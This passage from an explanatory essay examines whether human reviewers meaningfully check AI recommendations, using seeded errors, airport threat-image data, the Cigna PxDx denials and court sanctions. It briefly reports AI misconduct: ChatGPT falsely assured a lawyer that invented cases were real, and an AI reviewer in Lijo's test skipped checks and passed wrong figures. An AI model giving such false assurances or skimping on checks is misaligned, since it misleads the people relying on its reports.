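To hide a seeded case, the office puts it in the normal queue with a current date, a plausible name and an ordinary case number. Seeded cases should arrive at unpredictable times, and nobody on the review team should know which ones they are. A colleague can test whether they are recognizable by trying to pick them out of 20 cases, half of them seeded, using only the covers and summaries. If the colleague does much better than chance, something in the covers or summaries distinguishes the seeded cases.

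Removing the case matters most, because a forgotten seeded error could stop a real person's benefit. Someone outside the review team keeps a register of seeded cases, and the software blocks any letter, payment or change to a claimant's record for the cases listed. The block should be in place before the case enters the queue. Once the reviewer signs or refuses, the software reveals the test and shows the evidence. The person who keeps the register then checks that every seeded case has been removed. A hospital should use old scans on a separate reading list and never put a false finding in a current patient's record.

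The office must also keep seeded cases out of its statistics and any data it uses to retrain the AI. The audit guidance in the ICO's *Human review* asks organizations to prevent human review from introducing errors into the AI system's future decisions, and a planted mistake that a reviewer has signed would be such an error.

### How much a score can prove

A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 75%. The 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so the reviewer could be mediocre or very good. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 69% to 80%.

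A reviewer who catches all 60 of 60 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. The exact upper limit after *n* errors without a miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A reviewer would therefore have to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row to support a claim of missing no more than 1%. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the same rule to work out how many clean AI drafts a company must see before it stops checking them.

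An office can get a useful figure sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, since ten people with 20 seeded errors each provide 200 results. But the average can hide a failing reviewer, because a team that catches 75% of errors might consist of nine people who catch 83% and one who catches none. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one, but they are enough to identify someone who is missing nearly everything. A reviewer who catches none of 20 almost certainly has a true catch rate below 14%, which is enough to justify a conversation with them.

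### Fake bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have by far the most experience with seeded errors. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Threat image projection software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the security screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the fake disappears and the screener has to examine the bag again in case it also contains a real weapon.

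The projections also make threats less rare. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and a screener may never see a real bomb. Seeding a review queue would probably have the same effect, so it may improve the catch rate it measures. That is welcome, but an office that stops seeding shouldn't assume its last score still applies.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. To answer this, they measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and checked how closely the halves agreed.

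| Reliability | Suitable use | Projected threats needed per screener, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A first indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | Minimum when the score has consequences for the person | 214 |
| 0.9 | Preferable when the score has consequences | 481 |

The number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. By then most screeners were scoring so high that chance accounted for more of the remaining differences between them. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had likewise recommended pooling a lot of data and using a large, representative library of threats.

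The airport inserted fake threats into 2.9% of images. At that rate, a benefits reviewer with 40 cases a day would see about one seeded error a day, or roughly 125 in six months. Nobody has tested whether benefits reviewers differ from one another as much as screeners do. If they do, 125 seeded errors would be enough for a first indication of how well a reviewer catches errors, but not for a disciplinary decision.

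Buser and colleagues then tested whether the scores predicted performance outside the software. They used the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of almost 1,200 tests, and those with higher projection scores did better. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

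This is the best evidence that seeded errors measure a real ability. But screeners found a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so a screener who finds 90% of the fake threats will probably find fewer than 90% of actual weapons. The scores are therefore better for comparing people or tracking a team over time than for estimating how many real threats get through.

The study covered only one airport, and it could not measure false alarms because the software recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags contained liquids or electronics that broke the rules. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. An office can avoid this problem by checking whether each rejection was justified.

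### The ICO's "mystery shopping"

The ICO, the British regulator, has suggested something similar for people who review AI decisions. Its audit guidance describes "mystery shopping" exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI." This could mean giving reviewers misleading cases to see whether they disagree with the AI, or misleading them after they disagree to see whether they give in. Both would be worth testing. A reviewer may spot a wrong figure and still back down when the software repeats it, much as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment gave up right answers.

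Mystery shopping can reveal that reviewers are not checking, but it can't make them check, so the ICO's guidance goes too far in claiming that the exercise ensures meaningful input from them. The ICO lists mystery shopping as an option to consider, not an expectation, and gives no advice on how many cases to use or how to protect the people whose data is in them. Its expectations include logging every override with the reasons for it, and setting a target accuracy rate when people test the AI system.

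### What the weaker signs are worth

Seeded errors take work to prepare, so an office will also want to use the data it already has. Time spent, clicks, written reasons, overrides and case records can each reveal some meaningless signatures, but a reviewer can fake all of them.

**Time spent.** If a review is very short, the reviewer can't have checked the decision properly. Lijo models the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes as 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If *κ* is five minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes and a 6% chance in 18 seconds, the pace that Wells Fargo's schedule implied. An office can estimate its own minimum review time by timing someone who opens and reads the essential documents.

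A long review proves much less, because the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it. Extra effort doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle and those given only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

Falling review times are ambiguous too. In Lijo's model, a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm of a missed error should check less as the AI improves. If a missed error is as bad as losing ten hours of work, the worker should check for about 12 minutes when one draft in ten is wrong and about four minutes when one in 50 is wrong. The share of errors caught then drops from about 92% to 58%, although no more errors get through overall. Ten hours is a reasonable estimate of the harm from a wrong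 figure in a business report, but not from a family's lost income, so a benefits office should not accept that drop.

Reviewers may also speed up because they overestimate the AI's accuracy. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When its instructions understated the true error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the stated rate was correct. It also let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the correct rate. An office that sees review times fall should check what share of errors its reviewers catch before deciding whether the faster reviews are a problem.

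**Documents opened.** If the log shows that a reviewer never opened the payslip, they almost certainly didn't check its dates, unless they had a paper copy. This is good evidence that the signature is meaningless, and the verification score described earlier quantifies it. But a reviewer who knows about the log can click through every document in ten seconds. Even an honest reviewer can look at a document without noticing what it shows, as some of the Berlin students did. Asking reviewers for a detail that appears only in the document, such as the last day of the pay period, helps with both problems.

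Written reasons are most informative when they are bad. If a reviewer pastes the same sentence into 200 refusals, or repeats the AI's summary almost word for word, the office has no evidence that they looked at anything else. A specific reason that cites the source is better evidence, and a good explain-back answer is better still, but a chatbot can write either, so both need the spot checks and live questions described earlier.

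A reviewer who never overrides the AI may be signing everything without checking, or may not have seen many errors yet. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejects about 2.6% of recommendations, so has about a 7% chance of rejecting none of 100. Having no overrides after 100 cases is therefore only mildly suspicious. But the careful reviewer would almost certainly reject at least one of 1,000 recommendations, so if a reviewer has no overrides after 1,000 cases, either they aren't checking or the AI is far more accurate than the office believes.

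Managers should check how many rejections were correct rather than set a quota for them, because reviewers can meet a quota by rejecting cases at random. About 62% of the careful reviewer's rejections are correct, compared with 2% for someone who rejects at random. This takes little work, since a colleague has to recheck only the 26 rejected cases.

Override logs also leave out errors that people noticed but did not act on. The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They did so 21% of the time when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Judging by revisions alone, the experts would seem barely able to tell the difference, but they objected to 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings. The form should let reviewers record a doubt without having to reject the recommendation.

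**Whether someone can reconstruct the review.** In the opening post of a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. The user asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which model version made the recommendation and whether the clinician could still have intervened. Another participant points out that some of this exists only at the moment of decision, so the software has to capture it then. These are individual users' views, not the Commission's, but the practical point is sound. If the supplier updates the model in March, nobody can rerun February's version in August to see what the reviewer saw.

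Courts may also consider records. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, an Austrian court counted record keeping among the signs that a process was not solely automated. Other signs included training in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny of the results, discussion with the people affected and a right to independent review.

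An organization can't support its claim that a review was meaningful if nobody can reconstruct the review, even if the reviewer did it well. A complete record doesn't prove the claim either, because the software can capture everything on the screen while the reviewer ignores it. Someone can also add a convincing reason after a complaint arrives, so the software should timestamp and lock each entry. A colleague should occasionally take an old record, along with the file as it stood on the day of the decision, and try to work out which evidence led to that decision.

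### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded errors can differ from real ones. An office can plant only mistakes it has thought of, and the airport results suggest that people do better on tests than in reality. The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of errors planted. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of misread documents and 40% of omitted evidence. If the office plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a catch rate of 65%. If 80% of the AI's real errors are omissions, the true rate is only 50%. The office should report the catch rate for each type separately and weight the rates by how often each type turns up in appeals and random rechecks. Appeals alone would miss most wrongly granted benefits, because the people who receive them rarely complain.

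Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. Screeners have told researchers that they sometimes spotted a fake threat because it looked artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured how much this matters by having 83 professional screeners examine images from a real airport. In about one image in six, the fake threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, screeners would have missed only slightly more of the fake threats, 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

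Images of nearly empty bags and trays inflated the scores much more. When the researchers left them out, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. The lesson for an office is that putting the error in a realistically messy file matters more than removing small imperfections from the seeded case. A wrong pay period is much harder to spot among 60 pages of bank statements than in a two-page file.

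Familiarity with the test material is harder to rule out. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but they could not tell whether scores rose because screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images before. An office should retire a seeded case once a team has seen it, because colleagues discuss cases with each other.

The objection about trust deserves the most weight. Reviewers who feel that managers are trying to trap them may resent it, or may start hunting for planted errors instead of judging cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) argue that oversight depends on motivation as well as skill. They ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Many participants tried to check every test, which they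 found ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI worked, contribute meaningfully and have contact with colleagues. The researchers did not study secret testing, but planting errors without explanation would probably make the work feel less meaningful.

An office needs to keep only the choice of test cases secret. It can announce the program, explain how it protects claimants and show reviewers their own results immediately. Many reviewers may welcome this feedback, because they otherwise seldom learn whether they were right. The screeners in the airport study knew that the software was monitoring them, and their scores still predicted how they did in covert tests. The office should use early results to improve the training and the software. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, but an office that did this after 20 or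 40 seeded errors would often be rewarding or penalizing reviewers for luck.

### Sorting the signs

The thresholds below are for the invented office, where 2% of recommendations are wrong, and other organizations would need to set their own. A single sign from the left-hand column justifies a closer look but doesn't prove misconduct. A reviewer could fake most of the signs in the right-hand column individually, but would find it hard to fake a high catch rate on well-hidden errors while keeping false alarms low.

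| Sign | Points to a reflexive attestation | Ambiguous | Supports a meaningful attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Catches none of 20 | Catches 30 of 40, with no check on false alarms | Catches most of several hundred varied errors and rejects few correct recommendations |
| Agreement with the AI | Signs all of 1,000 cases | Signs all of 100 cases, or agrees 97% of the time | None: agreement alone never shows that someone checked |
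| Time spent | Less time than it takes to read the essential documents | A long review, or review times that fall as the AI improves | Enough time to check, together with a steady catch rate |
| Documents opened | Never opens the document that decides the case | Opens every document | Correctly records a decisive detail that the AI's summary leaves out |
| Written reasons | The same sentence in every case, or a copy of the AI's summary | A fluent, specific reason that nobody has checked | A reason that a colleague has traced to the source and that the reviewer can defend in person |
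| Overrides | Rejections that prove right no more often than random ones | A few overrides that nobody has rechecked | Overrides that usually prove right when a colleague rechecks them |
| Case record | Reasons that someone added after a complaint | A complete automatic record of what was on the screen | A time-locked record from which a colleague can identify the evidence behind the decision |

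## Time, authority and accountability

A reviewer who misses most seeded errors may be careless or may have too many cases. Someone who has to clear 500 cases in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a full walkthrough takes 12 minutes, that person can complete 40 a day, and the office would need 13 reviewers to cover all 500.

Telling the reviewer to concentrate on the important cases is only a partial solution. Thirty walkthroughs take six hours, which leaves 15 seconds for each of the other 470 cases. The office will still collect 500 signatures, but staff time limits how many can reflect an understanding of the decision.

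### When volume outgrows the reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states this limit as a formula. If *V* is the number of cases, *L* the time one case needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewers' available time, proper review is possible only when:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

For the reviewer with 500 cases, *V* × *L* is 6,000 minutes and *C* is 480, so the reviewer has time for 8% of the work. Naito, who builds on an earlier version of the argument, concludes that review becomes nominal when volume stays above capacity. Reviewers keep approving cases, but they skip some and skim the rest.

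An office may not notice this, because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong. With 500 cases a day and a catch rate of 80%, reviewers catch eight errors and miss two. If the volume doubles and the catch rate falls to 40%, they miss 12 but still catch eight, so a manager who counts caught errors would see no change.

Hiring helps for a while. If capacity stays fixed and the workload grows at a yearly rate *g*, the time until the work exceeds capacity is:

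years = ln(*C* ÷ (*V* × *L*)) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

If an office has twice the capacity it needs and its workload grows by 30% a year, the workload will exceed capacity after 2.6 years. Doubling the staff adds another 2.6 years, after which the office has to double it again. Slowing growth to 15% would extend the original 2.6 years to five, and stopping it would keep the workload within capacity. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, using countable features such as the length of a patent application to estimate the load.

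The model is theoretical, and Naito did not fit it to data from any institution. Naito does cite some evidence for its main assumption, from research on patent examiners. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours per application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

The argument applies best where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce, as with patents, court filings and scientific papers. Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, since the hospital controls the caseload and may be able to keep up. A benefits office falls in between, because it can't turn claimants away but can decide how many refusals its AI system proposes.

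### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those Cigna accepts as a reason for the billed test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

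According to internal documents, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Even if the director did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, that would leave less than ten seconds per claim.

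Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. "We literally click and submit," one said. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

The system made economic sense because a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had been paying many cheap claims because paying them cost less than reviewing them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is probably less than a conventional review would have cost.

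Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. In a fuller statement, it said that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims the system examines. It said that nobody is denied care because the review takes place after treatment. A physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also said that the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI.

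Matching codes against a list is an algorithm, though not AI. The distinction matters little here, because the doctor's signature is supposed to serve the same purpose in either case. The 94% figure also doesn't resolve the criticism, because it covers claims that no doctor had to check, and the dispute is about how carefully doctors checked the rest.

Cigna's lawyers gave a better answer in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients. They called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. A doctor could check quickly whether two codes match. But the denial also assumes that the code describes the patient correctly and completely, which a doctor can't check without opening the patient's records.

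Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He won his appeal seven months after the test, when an outside doctor read his records. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica later reported that a member of Congress, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, had written to Cigna, concerned that patients were paying for care their insurance should cover. Rodgers pointed to a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorizations, the approvals insurers require before treatment, though the rate for PxDx decisions may be different.

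The patients sued in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Three of the six patients also could not pursue the other claims, because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills.

The judge let the rest of the case continue. Cigna's insurance plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors made that decision by signing. Drozd rejected a reading that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so no court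 has yet found that the doctors worked at that speed.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two of the named patients remained in the case by August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that on October 30 the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The two sides proposed to exchange arguments on that question until March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

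### Arizona's rule on individual review

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires a medical director to "individually review the denial" before a health insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source."

Arizona already required a medical director to sign every such denial of prior authorization, explain it in writing and take responsibility for it, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*. Lawmakers then added a duty to review, which suggests they no longer trusted the existing requirements alone to ensure that a review took place.

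Signing denials in batches of 50 would clearly break the new rule. The rule is less clear about a director who looks at claims one at a time for five seconds each. The act sets no minimum time and does not require the director to open the patient's records or note what they looked at. A director who glances at the diagnosis code could claim not to have relied "solely" on the software. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, an earlier version would have prohibited insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds and made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without individual review. The enacted text has neither provision, does not mention AI and sets no penalty of its own.

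The law rightly requires review only for denials, leaving insurers free to automate approvals. To prove compliance, an insurer could have its directors record which fact in the patient's file supports each denial.

### What it costs to refuse

Reviewers need to be able to refuse to sign, as well as have enough time to review. If they have to sign every decision, right or wrong, their signatures are no evidence that the decisions are right, even if they have read the whole file.

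Regulators already expect reviewers to have the authority to change a decision, but daily working conditions can keep reviewers from using it, even when it is in their job description. Suppose signing takes one click and refusing takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to write a justification and discuss it with a manager. For a reviewer with a target of 40 cases a day, each refusal then takes up the time for more than one and a half walkthroughs. If the monthly scorecard counts only completed cases, the reviewers who find the most errors will look the slowest. The office can fix much of this by counting a refusal as completed work, allowing for the extra time, and asking for a reason of similar length whether the reviewer signs or refuses.

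Escalations should go to someone who knows the rules, can reverse the decision and has no target for the number of cases closed. The signers at Wells Fargo took their objections to the managers who had set the schedule, and the schedule got tighter. The person who hears escalations also needs time to review them. If careful reviewers reject 2.6% of 500 recommendations a day, 13 cases will need a second look, which will take more than four hours at 20 minutes each. If the senior person overrules the reviewer, the senior person should sign the decision, because otherwise the record will name someone who thought it was wrong.

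An organization must also decide what happens if nobody answers in time. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution during the Iraq war. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators also had confusing displays and too little training, so more time alone might not have saved the aircrews. The operators had formal authority to stop the system, but it was of little use because the system treated the lack of a veto as approval.

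In Arizona, if an insurer misses the deadline for a prior authorization, the law treats the request as granted, so the insurer bears the consequences of having too few reviewers. Similarly, a benefits office could keep paying until someone has reviewed the case. Such a deadline could tempt an overworked insurer to deny requests quickly, which is one reason to combine it with a duty to review each request individually.

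### Whether accountability makes people check

Organizations often assume that people take more care when they have to sign a decision. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a related idea in a flight simulator by telling some participants that they would have to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that these participants made fewer omission and commission errors than the others and performed better overall. *Check the box!* adds that the effect appeared when people were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

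Other experiments had less consistent results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers held them accountable.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through the data, and it may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

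The main experiment in *Check the box!* is closest to office work. Participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Before the task, the researchers told one group that the system could make errors, reminded another that they were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder about responsibility did not.

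People may check more when they expect someone to ask how they decided, which would explain most of these results. A reminder that "you are responsible" doesn't create that expectation, and neither does a signature that nobody follows up. The pilots' results fit this explanation less well, although professionals may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. The tasks also differed too much for a firm conclusion.

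Many researchers who study judgment recommend holding people accountable for how they reach a decision rather than for its outcome, because worrying about the outcome can make people defensive and less thoughtful. For a benefits office, this is a reason to ask reviewers to explain how they checked a sample of their cases, as in the live questioning described earlier. Punishing them for every reversed decision could lead them to refuse any doubtful claim.

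### Signatures and oaths

The best-known evidence that signing a form can itself change behavior has been discredited. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment with customers of a car insurer, who could pay less by understating their mileage. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms as a result.

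In 2020 the same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, published six new experiments, including a direct replication of one of the original laboratory studies with 1,235 people. Signing first made no difference. The following year, the researchers who write the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. An office therefore shouldn't expect moving the signature box to make reviewers more careful. This doesn't show that signatures are useless, since both versions of the form had one.

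There is better evidence for carefully worded promises. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a game, reported their income and paid tax on it, so they could keep more by lying. Ten of the oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople did but still failed to identify the most effective oaths.

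The same oaths might not work on reviewers. The players knew their true income and chose whether to lie about it. A reviewer who signs without checking usually believes the decision is right, so a promise to be honest may not make them check. A statement that asks for a detail from the file might do more, such as "I read the payslip, and the pay period is ___." No experiment described here tests that wording on reviewers. Since even experts are poor at predicting which words work, an office should try several versions and compare how often reviewers catch errors with each.

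### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Some lawyers in US federal courts have signed filings that cite cases an AI chatbot made up, even though they work under a strict signing rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Judges can punish a lawyer who signs without making that inquiry. Lawyers also have the training to check a citation, the authority to remove it, and an opponent with a reason to expose it if it is false.

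In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and asked it whether the cases it had supplied were real. It replied that they were. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. This was a reflexive attestation, because LoDuca relied on Schwartz, who had relied on ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

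Larger penalties followed. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from *Johnson v. Dunn*. The judge reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without rereading it. An office that lets AI edit a decision after the reviewer has checked it runs the same risk.

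A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 such cases worldwide by November 2025, including many by people who represented themselves. This count is not enough to conclude that a signature backed by sanctions doesn't work. Courts receive millions of filings, and nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed because they had to sign. The count also rises when opponents and judges get better at finding them.

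Scientific publishing offers a rough comparison. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. Apparently, no one was responsible for checking every reference, whereas a lawyer's opponent has a strong reason to do so.

The court cases suggest that a second name adds little protection if the second person relies on the first. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Cummings links shared work to "social loafing," the tendency to make less effort in a group, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. That goes too far for high-stakes cases, where a second person who works independently can catch errors. If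 the office wants two signatures, each signature should cover a check that the other signer did not make.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can protect the system in a similar way. When something goes wrong, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control, and the reputation of the technology and its makers survives. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the public heavily blamed the operators although the information in the control room was confusing.

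The legal scholar Ben Green made a related criticism of government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

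A signature can hide the people who made the important choices, as it did in the Cigna case. Executives designed PxDx, managers measured the doctors' speed, and the legal department approved the idea, according to a former official. The denial letters carried a doctor's name. Signers also tend to look more responsible than they are. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) found that outside observers, such as managers, may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust the system.

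There are good reasons to keep the reviewer's signature. In the flight-simulator results, people who expected to justify themselves made fewer mistakes, and without a named reviewer, the person affected would have nobody to question. But these reasons apply only to things the reviewer can control. It is reasonable to blame a reviewer who had 12 minutes and never opened the payslip. A reviewer who had 58 seconds could not have done the job, and one who checked everything in the file could not have known that the supplier had trained the system on faulty data.

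Splitting the attestation among the reviewer, the manager and the supplier would address much of the criticism. The reviewer would sign for the facts and judgment in a single case. The manager would certify each month that reviewers had enough time, giving the number of cases, the hours available and the share of seeded errors they caught. The supplier would sign for the system's accuracy on recent cases like the office's own. If a claimant wrongly lost a benefit, an investigator could find out whose statement was false. The manager would also have a personal reason to object to a target of 500 cases a day, which the reviewer alone has little power to change.

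### Alternatives to signing every case

When an office can't afford enough reviewers, it might examine fewer cases more thoroughly. Whether that catches more errors depends on how it chooses them. Lijo's model, introduced earlier, gives a reviewer a 17% chance of finding an error in 58 seconds and a 91% chance in 12 minutes, if the average error takes five minutes to find. With 500 cases a day, ten of them wrong, one reviewer could expect these results:

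| How the reviewer spends the day | Wrong recommendations among the cases reviewed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 cases, 58 seconds each | 10 | 1.7 |
| 40 random cases, 12 minutes each | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 40 high-risk cases that contain half the errors, 12 minutes each | 5 | 4.5 |

In this model, carefully reviewing 40 cases chosen at random catches fewer errors than skimming all 500. Careful review catches more only if the 40 cases include more than about 19% of the errors. However, the model overstates how many errors skimming catches, because it assumes that every second is useful. If opening the right document takes 45 seconds, skimming all 500 cases catches only 0.4 errors a day, fewer than careful review of 40 random cases.

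The office should choose cases by how much harm an error would do, as well as by how likely an error is. If 40 of the 500 recommendations would stop someone's benefit, those 40 should get the walkthroughs, since errors in them would do the most harm. The office should also include a few random cases to find kinds of error it didn't expect. Nobody should sign for unexamined cases. The office should record them as automated decisions and give the people affected the legal protections that apply to such decisions.

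Monitoring all cases together can reveal faults that careful reviewers miss. Schlicker and colleagues also called for organizations to monitor cases after their experiment with heart sounds. Once a benefits office learns that its AI misread one six-week payslip as monthly, it can search every file for pay periods longer than a month and correct any the AI misread. It can also compare refusal rates across months, employers and groups of claimants, and investigate sudden changes.

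Appeals are a poor substitute for this monitoring. If patients appealed 5% of 300,000 denials, the insurer would learn nothing about the other 285,000. Reviewing a random sample of 400 unappealed denials would estimate their error rate to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours, which is little work for a company of Cigna's size. But monitoring usually finds errors after they have done harm, so the organization has to be willing to reopen old decisions and repay people.

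Sometimes it is better not to use AI for a decision. If the reviewers' catch rate stays low after training and with enough time, their signatures offer little protection, and adding more signatures won't help. Avoiding AI may also be better when someone could lose their home because of a mistake and the file contains nothing to check the AI's prediction against. But people may make more mistakes than the AI in such cases, so the office should compare the two on old cases before deciding, looking at the worst errors as well as the average.

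An office can also use AI only for decisions in the person's favor. The software approves claims that clearly qualify, and people decide the rest from the original documents without seeing a recommendation to refuse. This resembles Cigna's description of PxDx as a way to speed up payment, except that a doctor would have to read the file before denying a claim. The office will wrongly approve some claims, spending money that could have helped others. But if a proper review costs more than the claim is worth, paying the claim is cheaper, as Cigna found before it built PxDx.
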